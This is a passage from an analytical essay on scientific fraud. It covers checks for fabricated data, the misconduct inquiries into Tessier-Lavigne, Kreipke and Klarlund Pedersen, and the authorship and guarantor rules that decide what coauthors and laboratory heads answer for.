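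Pruitt agreed that the repeats made the data unreliable. Laskowski wrote that she couldn't say exactly what had happened, but she didn't need to know to decide that the papers could not stand. She and Montiglio asked for a retraction of the later paper, and journals eventually withdrew all three spider papers she had written with Pruitt. Other coauthors of his began checking their own files and contacting editors.

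Gino's collaborators organised something similar on a larger scale. In 2023 Data Colada published evidence of fraud in four papers she had coauthored. One was the signing paper, where the evidence concerned a different study. Gino denies committing fraud. *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* includes a notice to her 148 coauthors that some of them were preparing a standard report on the papers they had written with her.

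Coauthors are well placed to do such audits because they have the original emails and attachments and know what the experiment was supposed to look like. But they also have a reason not to find problems, since they could lose their own papers, as Laskowski lost three that she had been very proud of.

### Testing a file without the raw data

Suppose that the statistician in the blood study receives four weekly protein readings for each of the 200 patients. After sorting the file by the readings for week 2 and then week 3, the statistician sees these rows:

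| Patient | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 36.3 |
| 131 | 46.3 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 36.3 |
| 176 | 39.5 | 47.1 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| 58 | 52.4 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 45.6 |

Patients 58 and 176 have the same reading in week 2, which is no cause for concern. If the readings are spread evenly over the 300 possible values from 30.0 to 59.9, any two patients have a 1 in 300 chance of matching in a given week. Two hundred patients make 19,900 pairs, so about 66 pairs should match.

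Patients 12 and 131 match three weeks in a row. The chance that a given pair would match by coincidence over a given three-week run is 1 in 300 × 300 × 300, or 1 in 27 million. Four weeks contain two such runs, so the 19,900 pairs in the file give 39,800 opportunities for a match. A match like this should therefore appear in about 1 in 700 files of genuine data.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Real readings cluster around an average, and if this makes matches as common as they would be with only 100 possible values, the figure rises to 1 file in 25. A patient's readings also tend to be similar from week to week, which raises it further. One repeated run is therefore a reason to ask a question, but dozens would be very hard to explain by chance.

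Next the statistician counts final digits. Among 800 machine readings, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 80 times, give or take 8 or 9. If 130 readings end in 7, the excess is nearly six times the normal variation, though it could still have an innocent cause, such as the machine rounding in an unusual way. People often round numbers they write down themselves, so the absence of round numbers was suspicious in the mileage file, whose readings were supposedly handwritten.

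Each of these tests needs an innocent explanation to compare against, and a record that could decide between the two.

| Test | Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the rows in several ways | Repeated runs of values | Someone pasted a block twice | Notebook, video or machine log |
| Count final digits | One digit far too common, or no rounding in handwritten numbers | The machine reports in fixed steps | Original forms or machine files |
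| Plot the values | A flat shape or a sudden cut-off | Someone excluded extreme cases | The export before any exclusions |
| Compare the groups before treatment | A large difference | Random assignment failed | The assignment list |
| Compare totals with public figures | More deaths than the country recorded | A hospital in the wrong category | Confirmation from the hospital |
| Open the original file | Extra sheets, mixed fonts or an unexpected editor | Someone merged two files | Earlier versions and the emails that carried them |

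All of this takes an afternoon at most, and the receiver should do it before writing the article. The receiver should also keep the file exactly as it arrived, because a conversion like Laskowski's can remove sheets, fonts and properties that later turn out to matter.

Laskowski now checks every dataset for duplicates, repeated sequences and suspiciously precise relationships, including those she produces herself. It would be harsh to fault her for not doing so in 2013, when she followed her field's recommendations. But the case is now well known, so a researcher who skips the search for duplicates today has less of an excuse.

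### What only the originator's records can settle

A file that fails these tests needs an explanation, but passing them doesn't prove that the data are real. If the person who made up the mileages had drawn them from a bell curve and rounded some of them, Data Colada would have had much less to find.

No test on the numbers can show that a reading came from a patient's blood. To check that, the statistician needs printouts from the machine itself, but only for some of the patients. If the technician invented 30 of the 200 patients, as in the earlier example, and the statistician asks for the printouts of 10 patients picked at random, the chance of picking at least one invented patient is about 81%. With 20 patients, it is about 97%. This check works only if the printouts come straight from the machine or from someone other than the technician.

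The originator's records can also show where in the chain the data changed. In the mileage case, the spreadsheet that Ariely sent to Mazar cannot show this on its own, but it could be compared with the insurer's copy. If the two matched, the problem would lie with the insurer, and if they differed, someone had altered the data later.

A published paper may not reveal who collected its data. The psychologist William Hart of the University of Alabama was the sole author of an article based on data that a graduate student had collected. A university investigation found that the student had altered the data and that Hart did not know this when the article appeared. As Discover points out, the retraction notice did not name the student. Readers of the original article would naturally have assumed that Hart had gathered the data himself.

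### Journal rules on access to data

In September 2020 *The Lancet* responded to the Surgisphere affair by requiring that more than one author directly access and verify the data, and that the article name those authors. If academics worked with a company, at least one of the named authors must come from the academic side. All authors must also sign a statement that they had full access to the data, according to FDAnews' *The Lancet Bolsters Standards for Research Based on Real-World Data*. The Lancet's guidelines (2024) still require at least two authors to access and verify the data, and ask every contributor to state what they did.

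This rule would have stopped the Surgisphere paper if the authors had followed it honestly. It would have done much less in the other two cases, because Ariely and Mazar had both opened the mileage file and Laskowski had the whole spider dataset. Two authors can rerun an analysis, get the same answer and still not know where the numbers came from. The rule would be stronger if the named authors had to state what they had compared the data with.

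Journals can also require authors to post their data, which Data Colada recommends. In *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025) also call data sharing a frontline defence against misconduct. The problems in both the mileage and the spider data came to light because the files were public. But the mileage file went online eight years after the paper, and the spider data had been public for years before anyone noticed the repeats. Outsiders can find problems in posted data that the coauthors missed, but this doesn't excuse the coauthors from checking the data themselves.

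The newest dispute concerns authors who never receive a data file. TriNetX is a commercial platform on which researchers choose groups of patients from hospital records and run standard analyses. Most of them see only totals, averages and estimated risks. In Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals about authors' access* (2026), the biostatistician Stephen Rhodes and two colleagues count more than 4,400 articles that mention the platform. Many journals have authors sign a statement that they had "full access to all the data in the study". *Is "Full Access to All the Data" Necessary?* (2026) estimates that up to 100 articles in the JAMA family of journals carry a false statement of this kind.

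Rhodes, who has used the TriNetX platform in his own papers, objects that the company decides how to clean the records and convert their medical codes, and that neither authors nor readers can inspect those decisions. The underlying records also keep changing, so researchers may be unable to reproduce their own results. Nobody in this dispute alleges that TriNetX invents patients. Rhodes and his colleagues doubt that journals should accept such work at all. They say that if journals do accept it, authors should state that they had no access to the data, and journals should correct articles that claim otherwise, or retract them where the authors misrepresented their access.

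The corrections are justified because the statements are untrue. A complete ban is harder to defend, because hospitals have good reasons to protect patients' records and some questions need data from many hospitals. But readers learn from an honest disclaimer only that nobody on the author list has checked the records. Watson and colleagues asked Surgisphere for totals for each hospital and an independent repeat of the analysis, which are more useful than a disclaimer. A company can often provide such totals without releasing individual records, and the authors can then ask a few of the hospitals whether the totals match their own.

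## What must the head of a laboratory check?

The academics who published Surgisphere's results could not make the company open its files. The head of a laboratory has much more power over the people who produce the data. He or she has a say in who works there and can usually ask to see any notebook or image file. So when someone in the laboratory fabricates or falsifies results, outsiders naturally ask why the head did not notice.

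Investigators have judged laboratory heads by three tests. Reasonable care is the care a competent scientist in the same position would take. Gross negligence is a serious failure of ordinary care. Recklessness means going ahead with indifference to a risk that the material is false. None of the tests requires proof that the head knew about the fabrication.

Suppose again that the technician in the blood study has invented readings for thirty patients. A professor who checks a few readings against the machine's printouts, and happens to pick only real patients, has probably taken reasonable care. A professor who has not asked anyone for a printout in ten years may be grossly negligent. A professor who learns that the clinic was closed the week those patients supposedly joined, and submits the article anyway, is reckless. Real cases are harder to classify, partly because investigators often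 cannot establish who made the false data or what the head of the laboratory saw.

### Manipulated images in Tessier-Lavigne's laboratories

In November 2022 the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, then president of Stanford University, faced public allegations that some of his papers contained manipulated images. Stanford's trustees hired Mark Filip, a former federal judge, to lead a review. His team recruited a panel of five prominent scientists, who examined twelve papers. The team also collected more than 50,000 documents and met with Tessier-Lavigne seven times (Filip, 2023).

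He was not a principal author (first, last or corresponding) on seven of the papers. He had typically supplied a strain of mice, discussed the overall approach or commented on a draft. The panel concluded that a reasonable scientist in that position would not have been expected to detect any misconduct. Beasley's committee had reasoned similarly about Kloc, who supplied Schön's crystals.

Tessier-Lavigne was a principal author of the other five papers, which appeared between 1999 and 2009. In at least four of them, the panel found apparent manipulation by other people. Many of the altered images were blots, in which dark bands show the proteins in a sample. In a 1999 paper in *Cell*, one blot appeared in three figures as if it came from three separate experiments. Another blot from that paper appeared in *Science* in 2001 as if it came from a different experiment. Nobody had publicly identified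 either duplication before, despite years of scrutiny.

The panel found no evidence that Tessier-Lavigne had taken part in the manipulation or known about it, and it did not consider him reckless. It also concluded that "a scientist exercising reasonable care could not have been expected" to detect the misconduct at the time. One of its reasons was that outsiders had missed several of the manipulations even with image-analysis tools that became available 15 to 20 years later.

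This argument is weaker than it looks, because outsiders had only the published pictures. The panel's forensic consultants also had some of the computer files in which laboratory members had assembled the figures. When they separated the layers in one file, they saw that someone had built a blot by stacking pieces of images. The head of the laboratory could have asked for those files when the paper was being written. But taking a colleague's figure apart would have been unusual in 1999, since the field only began to develop standards for digital images in the mid-2000s. A careful reader could also easily have missed the repeated blot, because one copy was a mirror image of another.

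The panel decided that a careful scientist would have missed the manipulation, but this does not show that Tessier-Lavigne was careful. A head who never looks at original data could benefit from the same finding if the fabricator was skilful enough.

The panel found a different problem in the fifth paper, which lacked the rigour expected of such important work. Published in *Nature* in 2009, when Tessier-Lavigne worked at the biotechnology company Genentech, the paper proposed a mechanism for the death of nerve cells that seemed very promising for Alzheimer's research. The panel concluded that press reports were mistaken in claiming that Genentech had investigated the paper and found fraud.

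A central claim was that a fragment of one protein attached to another protein at a particular place. In 2008 a different Genentech laboratory got inconsistent results when it tested this, before and after the authors submitted the paper. Tessier-Lavigne told the panel that he had never received the full results and would have done more experiments if he had known how inconsistent they were. The claim later proved wrong.

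The statistics also contained elementary mistakes. Some calculations included the average of the measurements as if it were another measurement. For example, with three readings of 8, 10 and 12, the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in their average, is about 1.15. Adding the average of 10 as a fourth reading reduces it to about 0.82, so the result looks more precise than it is.

The panel considered both what Tessier-Lavigne knew about the manipulated images and what he could reasonably have detected. But it concluded mainly that he had not known about the poor quality of the *Nature* work, which leaves open whether he should have known. He could have found the statistical mistake by going through one spreadsheet with the person who made it, and he could have asked the other laboratory for all its results.

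The panel also found that different people had manipulated data or fallen short of accepted practice in Tessier-Lavigne's laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco, at Stanford and at Genentech. Many former members praised his mentoring and rigour. Some said the culture rewarded "winners", who produced favourable results, and marginalised "losers", who struggled to. The panel did not find that he wanted this culture, but it called the frequency of the problems unusual and suggested he might have been able to improve his oversight.

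This criticism is mild, but an inquiry into individual images can miss the problem it describes. The laboratory may have made manipulation more likely even if each manipulation was practically impossible to see. A head can notice without forensic software that junior researchers are afraid to report a failed experiment. In 2010 several members of the Genentech laboratory did bring Tessier-Lavigne their suspicions about a colleague. Genentech investigated and dismissed the colleague, and Tessier-Lavigne withdrew a paper that a journal had already accepted. However, he heard these suspicions too late to be warned before the five papers with problems were published.

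### What he did after warnings

The panel criticised Tessier-Lavigne more firmly for how he responded when people told him about problems. Within weeks of one of the 2001 *Science* papers being published, a colleague pointed out that it used the same picture of a nerve cell for two different time points. Tessier-Lavigne replied in writing that he would contact the journal. He confirmed that the laboratory had a correct picture but never contacted the journal, and his only explanation later was that he had forgotten.

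In 2015 anonymous commenters on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, raised concerns about the *Cell* paper and two *Science* papers. Tessier-Lavigne took more trouble this time, contacting both journals and drafting corrections, although one coauthor was uncooperative. *Cell* decided that its paper didn't need a correction. *Science* agreed to publish two corrections but didn't, and later admitted its mistake. Tessier-Lavigne last asked about them in June 2016, around the time he was moving to the Stanford presidency. In March 2021, after another complaint on PubPeer, he drafted an email asking *Science* what had happened but didn't send it.

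The draft corrections were also partly wrong. Tessier-Lavigne believed that PDF software had split the images into overlapping tiles, which made them look spliced. He got this idea from anonymous comments on PubPeer and tested it himself. The panel believed that he was sincere, but its experts found that tiling could not explain at least some of the alterations. He had accepted a reassuring explanation without an independent check, as Mazar had when Ariely told her that he had switched the labels in the mileage file.

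He handled the *Nature* paper differently. As his laboratory found mistakes in it, he published papers in 2012, 2014 and 2015 that revised its claims, but he did not correct or retract it. The panel considered this within normal scientific practice but "suboptimal", given how much attention the paper had received. Someone who read only the 2009 paper would not have known that its authors had changed their minds.

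The duty to correct is easier to justify than a duty to detect. A head who has received a specific complaint doesn't have to guess which of hundreds of images to examine, and writing to a journal takes little time. The head is also one of the few people the journal's editors will listen to. Tessier-Lavigne could be excused for forgetting once, but he had several reminders between 2001 and 2021.

American misconduct rules focus on the fabrication itself, so a head who merely leaves a false paper uncorrected has not necessarily committed misconduct. A warning about the data matters more if the head then uses the same data in a new article or grant application, because the head now knows about the risk and going ahead without checking may well be reckless.

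Tessier-Lavigne told the panel that he would retract the *Cell* paper and both *Science* papers, and he announced his resignation as president in July 2023. The dispute was still going in August 2026, when Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed an attempt by Stanford's former president to refute fraud allegations. The panel did not find that he committed fraud, so its criticisms do not depend on the outcome of that dispute.

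### Kreipke's mislabelled images

Christian Kreipke studied brain injuries in rats at Wayne State University in Detroit. He joined José Rafols's laboratory as a research assistant in 2004 and took it over in late 2009. In February 2011 a former graduate student complained that Kreipke had misrepresented data. The university investigated and dismissed him a year later. In 2016 ORI charged him with 64 instances of misconduct in seven grant applications, three articles, five posters and a book, and proposed to bar him from federal funding for ten years.

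Kreipke appealed to Keith Sickendick, an administrative law judge at HHS, who heard the evidence afresh and issued his decision in May 2018. Most of the charges concerned pictures or graphs that appeared in several places with different labels. One image of bright specks on a black background was supposed to show damaged nerve cells. In three grant applications it was labeled as coming from a rat that had received an antibody, but in an article and several posters it was labeled with the name of a drug, clazosentan.

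Sickendick said he lacked the expertise to tell which treatment the picture showed. But he could see that the specks were in the same places and inferred that at least one label was probably false. Kreipke then admitted at the hearing that the clazosentan labels were wrong.

ORI did not prove that Kreipke created or labelled any of the false images, or that he knew they were false. Everyone in the laboratory could use the computers where investigators found images. ORI's main investigator did not establish his own qualifications, and the people who seized and copied the hard drives did not testify. Rafols refused to be interviewed, and the university did not seize his computer until August 2012, well after it finished its investigation. Sickendick thought other people were probably implicated, but nobody had charged them.

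The remaining question was whether Kreipke had been reckless. Sickendick found it inexplicable that the rule in force at the time did not define the word. He decided that researchers are reckless if they use false material "without exercising proper care or caution", ignore or are indifferent to the risk that it is false, and so harm the research process or waste public money. He rejected a lower standard that would have required ORI to show only that Kreipke should have known the material was false.

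Kreipke accepted that he was responsible as the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a grant. But he said in his defence that he took it "on good faith" that his collaborators had validated their data, and that scientists do not commonly ask a collaborator for proof.

Another researcher, Paula Dore-Duffy, supported him on this point. She had used images from the laboratory in her own grant applications without verifying them. She said in a separate investigation by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that she had known Rafols for 25 or 30 years and would have accepted his laboratory's work without question unless she saw something wrong.

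Sickendick accepted that people in Detroit might have worked this way, and he noted that ORI had not rebutted the evidence. But he rejected the custom as a defence. He reasoned that anyone who applies for federal research money has a duty to ensure the integrity of the work, and that a local custom cannot override that duty when it leads to false reports.

This is much stricter than the approach of Beasley's committee, which gave Schön's coauthors credit for following the accepted practices of their field. It prevents a careless laboratory from setting its own standard, but it also weakens a protection for the accused. ORI must show that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice, and Sickendick held that breaking the federal rule was enough to show this. Almost any use of false data would then qualify as a significant departure. Misconduct therefore differs from an ordinary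 mistake mostly in the person's state of mind, and Sickendick's definition leaves open how much checking counts as proper care.

The finding of recklessness is easier to defend from the facts than from the definition. In March 2009 Kreipke submitted a grant application in which the image with the bright specks represented the antibody treatment. In May 2010 he emailed colleagues a draft article in which the same image represented clazosentan. He was the principal investigator on the application and the first author of the article, so he could have compared the two without asking anyone for data. He had also told the university that staff kept data on various personal and university computers, that notebooks lay scattered around the laboratory, and that he did not do the experiments himself. A head who runs a laboratory this way has good reason to expect images to get mixed up.

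One wrong picture would look like an honest error, but repeated mix-ups are harder to excuse. Sickendick found 23 proven instances, all in Kreipke's own grant applications or in articles and posters on which Kreipke was first author. Sickendick also held that an honest mistake did not disprove recklessness. This makes sense, because a person can sincerely believe a label is correct without taking any care to check.

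Sickendick reduced the proposed ban to five years, partly because ORI had proved fewer than half of its allegations and had not shown that Kreipke acted knowingly. He also declined to punish Kreipke for defending himself or showing no remorse, since Kreipke believed he had done nothing wrong. Retraction Watch's *After years of court battles, former Wayne State researcher barred* (2018) reports that the case had by then involved eight years of allegations, two federal agencies and several lawsuits.

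One of those disputes shows how the result can depend on the legal test. Kreipke also worked for the VA, which found him guilty of misconduct and let his appointment expire. He complained that the VA was retaliating against him for reporting problems with grants. In March 2017 another administrative judge decided in his favour. She found that he had been lax in overseeing the laboratory but that the inaccuracies could have been inadvertent. The VA needed clear and convincing evidence in her case, and she required the VA to show that he had intended to deceive. Sickendick needed only a preponderance of the evidence and no intent to deceive, so he could accept that Kreipke had been lax and still reach a different result.

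### How far does the Kreipke ruling go?

The best-known commentary on the ruling is *Are you liable for misconduct by scientific collaborators?* by Goldstein, a lawyer who defends scientists in misconduct cases. He warns that senior scientists can no longer accept data from anyone, even in their own laboratories, without insisting on some validation. He also reports Sickendick's view that a principal investigator or first author is presumably responsible for the content of the work, while other contributors are not liable just because their names are on it.

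That distinction is sensible, but Goldstein overstates the case for Kreipke. He writes that Kreipke did not falsify any data, whereas Sickendick found only that ORI had failed to prove that he did. Goldstein also describes the problem as a failure to detect another scientist's falsification, but nobody established who mislabeled the images or whether that person did it on purpose.

Goldstein predicted that investigators would refer to the Kreipke ruling for many years. In 2023, Stanford's panel based its definition of recklessness on that ruling and another from 2018. The definition included both "indifference to the truth" and a lack of proper caution about the risk of fabrication. The panel cleared Tessier-Lavigne of recklessness, although Sickendick had not cleared Kreipke.

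The results are compatible because Tessier-Lavigne would have had to discover that someone had secretly altered an image, while Kreipke could have noticed the same image with two labels in his own documents. The panel focused on whether care would have revealed the problem, and Sickendick on whether Kreipke had taken any. A fair inquiry should consider both questions. It would be harsh to blame a head for missing something that nobody could have found, but a head who never checks anything should be criticised even if the fabricator was clever.

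### Klarlund Pedersen and gross negligence

Denmark used a different test, under which a government agency, the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, could find a researcher guilty of "scientific dishonesty" for gross negligence as well as for deliberate deception. In 2011 the agency received a complaint about Bente Klarlund Pedersen, a well-known exercise physiologist at the University of Copenhagen. The agency's *DRAFT* (2013) lists the disputed articles, including a 2003 study of a protein in muscle fibres after exercise, which she had written with Milena Penkowa, a scientist later found guilty of misconduct in a related case.

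The agency ruled against Klarlund Pedersen in December 2013. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, it held that she had acted negligently by reusing experimental data in several articles and by failing to notice that a researcher she was overseeing had manipulated microscope images. After she asked for a review, the agency reduced the number of articles involving misconduct from six to four, out of the twelve it had examined, according to Retraction Watch's *Danish committee rejects much of Klarlund Pedersen’s appeal of misconduct findings* (2014).

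She took the case to the Eastern High Court, which cleared her on February 18, 2015. The agency had to pay about $61,000 in costs and decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court. In the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty's *Committee will not appeal misconduct ruling*, however, the agency maintained that the court had not overruled its professional judgement of what had been good scientific practice when she wrote the articles.

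If the agency read the judgment correctly, Klarlund Pedersen's practice could have been poor without being dishonest. That distinction is a good one, because people normally call someone dishonest for deceiving others, and a scientist who overlooks a manipulated picture has not deliberately deceived anyone. A finding that she had supervised the work badly would have been less damaging and probably easier to defend. Beasley's committee had made the same distinction, treating a coauthor's professional responsibility separately from misconduct.

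### The new American definition

The 2024 HHS rule, now in force, defines "recklessly," a word that Sickendick had to interpret for himself. Researchers act recklessly if they propose, perform, review or report research "with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism."

The new definition refers to a "known" risk and doesn't mention care. The test Sickendick set for ORI referred only to "the risk" and mentioned a lack of proper care, although at one point he also described recklessness as acting without proper caution despite a known risk. On a plain reading of the new definition, a head who was careless but unaware of any risk is no longer reckless.

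Whether this would have helped Kreipke depends on what counts as knowing about a risk. Every scientist knows that some people fabricate data. If this general knowledge is enough, the new word changes little, and any head who never checks data could be reckless. If the head must have had a specific warning, such as a complaint or an impossible number, many careless heads would not count as reckless.

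The stricter reading gives heads a reason not to look. A professor who finds something odd in the printouts knows about a risk and has to act on it, while one who never examines them can say that there was no warning. A fair reading would therefore also count risks that a head can see in how the laboratory works. If the professor knows that one technician controls all the samples and that nobody keeps the printouts, that is a known risk even if no particular measurement looks suspicious.

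The 2024 rule also settles part of the argument about custom by tying accepted practice to the federal rules and to the norms of the whole community of researchers who seek the department's funding. Kreipke had argued that the relevant community was Wayne State, which would be even harder to argue now.

HHS's draft rule included a list of possible respondents that would have required institutions to consider the principal investigator in every case. HHS dropped the list, and the final rule lets institutions decide whom to consider.

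Dropping the list was reasonable, since most heads of laboratories where someone cheats are probably innocent. But the Kreipke case shows what can go wrong when an institution closely investigates only one person. Rafols had run the laboratory for several of the years in question, and his name was on some of the disputed documents. Because Wayne State never properly investigated his role, Sickendick could not tell who had done what. An institution can avoid this by securing everyone's records at the start, without accusing anyone.

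### Checks that only the head can arrange

The head of a large laboratory can't personally verify every result, and personal review doesn't always work. Ben Bonavida, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reviewed a student's data and still missed the fabrication. A head who reviews finished data with the person who produced them also needs to check a record that person did not create, or have someone else repeat an experiment.

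The head can also decide how the laboratory keeps its records. In Kreipke's laboratory, a list of every published image, with the name of the original file, the animal and its treatment, would probably have prevented many of the mix-ups. When somebody wanted to use the picture of bright specks for clazosentan, the list would have shown that it belonged to the other treatment. Such a list would also make it much easier to find out later who had supplied an image, though it would not stop a determined fabricator.

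Tessier-Lavigne's papers suggest a different check. Before submitting an article, the head could choose one or two figures at random and ask to see the original scans and the files used to assemble the figures. This takes perhaps an hour. The head should choose the figures, because a fabricator would offer genuine ones.

Readers who had worked in industry made similar suggestions in response to Goldstein, describing laboratories where a second person signs the notebooks and auditors visit regularly. One recommended that academic heads look at raw data with their trainees and visit the laboratory more than once a year. Another warned that these controls tend to disappear when companies analyse their data, so industry is not a perfect model. Small academic groups may also be unable to afford audits.

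Finally, a head can ask to see failed experiments as well as successful ones. The 2009 *Nature* paper might have been more accurate if Tessier-Lavigne had received all the inconsistent results. Junior researchers are more likely to share such results if the head does not treat them as losers when experiments fail.

Laboratory heads can already get some idea from the cases of what investigators will look for, but whether the threat of punishment would make more of them run such checks is a separate question.

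| Case | Role | Test | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessier-Lavigne: seven papers | Coauthor, but not a principal author | What a reasonable scientist in his position would have detected | Not expected to notice any misconduct | None for these papers |
| Tessier-Lavigne: five papers | Principal author and head of the laboratory | Knowledge, recklessness and reasonable care | No misconduct or recklessness, though others apparently manipulated data in at least four papers | He said he would retract three papers |
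| Tessier-Lavigne: response to warnings | Principal author | Whether he corrected the record decisively and openly | He repeatedly failed to do so | Public criticism; he resigned as Stanford's president |
| Kreipke | Principal investigator or first author | Recklessness: lack of proper care and indifference to the risk | Reckless in 23 of 64 alleged instances | Five-year ban from federal funding |
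| Klarlund Pedersen | Senior scientist and coauthor | Gross negligence | Guilty in 2013; cleared by a court in 2015 | Three articles retracted; the agency paid costs |

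## Should co-authors answer for fabrication they did not know about?

Stanford's panel and the judge in the Kreipke case each reviewed one senior scientist's past conduct. Journals and academies have to write rules before anyone knows of a problem, and those rules must cover every author on a paper, including those with no power over the person who cheats.

Suppose all five people who produced the blood study sign it as authors. The technician invents the thirty readings. The data manager notices that the samples never arrived and says nothing. The statistician, the junior doctor and the professor notice nothing. However, the professor has agreed to be the guarantor, the named author who answers for the integrity of the whole paper.

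One view is that only the technician should answer for the fraud. Another is that anyone who knew about it should answer too, including the data manager. Some journals would hold the professor answerable as guarantor, whether or not the professor knew about it. On the broadest view, all five should answer, including a statistician who did the analysis correctly.

Supporters of these views may disagree less than they seem to, because "answer for" can mean either explaining what happened or accepting punishment. Few people would object to asking the statistician for old emails, but banning them from funding for five years is much harder to justify.

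### What the current rules ask of authors

The best-known authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Hussinger and Pellens (2019) report in *Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams* that by July 2018 about 4,500 journals had asked the committee to list them as following its recommendations. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authors must contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically review the text, approve the final version, and agree to be "accountable for all aspects of the work".

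Helgesson and Eriksson read that phrase as a duty to cooperate, for example by handing over research protocols and emails, because the same sentence makes authors accountable for ensuring that someone investigates and resolves any questions about the paper. Some commentators take it more broadly, to mean that every author is responsible for everything. The history supports the narrower view, since ICMJE added this condition in August 2013 because some authors could not or would not answer questions about possible misconduct, according to *Authorship*, an article from a network of journal editors. On that view, the statistician must help investigators trace the thirty readings but does not share the technician's guilt.

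In *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (2018), McNutt and colleagues recommended a clearer authorship standard for journals in all fields. Under this standard, authors are personally accountable for their own contributions and agree to see that questions about anyone else's part are resolved.

ICMJE also expects authors to have "confidence in the integrity of the contributions of their co-authors", but it doesn't explain what that confidence should be based on. A statistician could claim it because she has known the technician for ten years or because she has compared the file with the machine's printouts.

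In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on access to data, under which all authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data, and editors may ask which authors did. Surgisphere's academic coauthors would apparently not have met this requirement. But even when all authors are able to review the data, it's possible that none of them will.

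European academies have gone further towards collective responsibility. The 2017 code of their federation, ALLEA, made all authors "fully responsible for the content of a publication, unless otherwise specified." *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (ALLEA, 2023) drops "fully" but still requires authors to agree to be responsible for the content unless the publication specifies otherwise. ALLEA (2026) expects to publish the next revision in 2028.

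Helgesson and Eriksson objected to the 2017 wording because authors seldom specified any limits on their responsibility, so the exception protected almost nobody. If the academies wanted authors to describe who did what, they should have said so. The 2023 code does ask for a statement of each author's contributions where possible, but ALLEA does not explain whether such a statement counts as specifying otherwise. A statistician whose entry reads "analysed the data" cannot tell whether it limits her responsibility to the analysis.

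Other parts of the code weigh against punishing everyone. Institutions must presume accused researchers innocent until proven otherwise, and any sanction must be proportionate to the violation. ALLEA also lists ignoring other people's apparent violations as an unacceptable practice, which would apply to the data manager. A committee could use the code to demand an explanation from all five authors but would have trouble using it to punish the statistician.

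### Contributors and guarantors

Rennie, Yank and Emanuel proposed the guarantor in 1997 as part of a larger reform. Fraudulent papers by the researchers John Darsee and Robert Slutsky had listed co-authors who had done little or none of the work. According to *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?*, some of them happily accepted the credit and then disowned the papers when people began to ask questions.

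Rennie and his colleagues wanted to replace authors with contributors, each listed with a description of their work. Some contributors would also be guarantors. As *Authorship Matrix* summarises the proposal, guarantors should have contributed substantially and made an added effort to organise, oversee and double-check the whole project. The double-checking is important because without it, a guarantor has only agreed in advance to take the blame.

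Half of this reform succeeded. Hussinger and Pellens report that by 2019, 11 of the 15 top multidisciplinary journals required authors to disclose their contributions. William Hart was the sole author of an article based on data that a student had altered. A contribution statement could have shown readers that someone else collected the data.

But contributors have not replaced authors. In *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain that committees that assess researchers have no robust way to account for contributors, so people listed only as contributors would lose credit. They recommend keeping authorship and describing each author's part with CRediT, a standard list of roles. They think holding every author accountable for all of a paper is often unrealistic, but that each team must name at least one person responsible for the quality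 and integrity of the whole.

Many universities give their researchers little help with this. Kiermer and colleagues report a 2024 search of the websites of 146 leading American research universities. Of these, 145 had some kind of authorship guidelines, but only 61 explicitly connected credit with accountability, and 59 told prospective authors to meet and discuss what they expected of each other.

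Journals have been slower to adopt guarantors than contribution statements. The medical journal *BMJ* requires a guarantor, who must accept full responsibility for the work, have had access to the data and have controlled the decision to publish. The American Psychological Association gives a similar role to the primary author. ICMJE describes a corresponding author, who mainly handles forms and letters, but its section on authorship does not mention a guarantor.

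Helgesson and Eriksson accept that having a guarantor may work in a small group, where a senior researcher can have full control. They reject the idea for large collaborations, whose leaders cannot check everything. They think someone must still have task responsibility for planning the study and fitting its parts together, but nobody should take full moral responsibility for what everyone else does.

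This objection is good when a guarantor promises that every result is true, but much weaker when the promise is that certain checks took place. The professor may not understand the protein measurements well enough to verify them but can still confirm that someone other than the technician compared the file with the printouts. If nobody did, the professor has broken a promise they could have kept.

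### Blame for what people knew or suspected

Helgesson and Eriksson argue that coauthors should be held responsible for misconduct only if they took part in it, encouraged it, or knew about or suspected it and did not take appropriate action. They want science to treat wrongdoing as people treat it elsewhere, where blame normally requires intention or recklessness. By this standard, the technician and the data manager in the blood study are responsible, and so would be a professor who told the technician to get the missing readings "one way or another".

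Coauthors still have to pay attention. Helgesson and Eriksson list seven kinds of events that should make coauthors act. The examples from the blood study are invented.

| Warning sign | How it might look in the blood study |
|---|---|
| Direct evidence of plagiarism or manipulated data | An older copy of the file has different readings for the same patients |
| Results that look a bit too good | Every treated patient improves by almost the same amount |
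| More output than the time allows | The technician reports a week's worth of measurements after one afternoon |
| Planned outcomes that disappear | The study was meant to measure symptoms, but the draft leaves them out |
| Passing remarks about procedures that sound wrong | The technician mentions "filling in" a few gaps |
| Descriptions, data or images that a coauthor knows to be incorrect | A slide uses a graph from a different drug |
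| Exaggerated conclusions | The draft urges all hospitals to change their treatment |

Most of these signs are not proof. Someone may have put the wrong graph on a slide by mistake, and a remark overheard in the cafeteria may give an unfair picture. But Helgesson and Eriksson think it is a problem if a coauthor ignores a series of such hints. The coauthor can make a formal report, tell a superior or the head of the project, or call a meeting. A superior or the head of the project may do best to confront the suspected person first. Someone who learns of a suspicion can delete files, so it is sensible to copy the data beforehand.

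When members of a group tell others about a suspicion, the people they tell also become responsible for acting on it. Once the Groningen student took doubts about Stapel's data to one of his close colleagues, that colleague had a duty to act.

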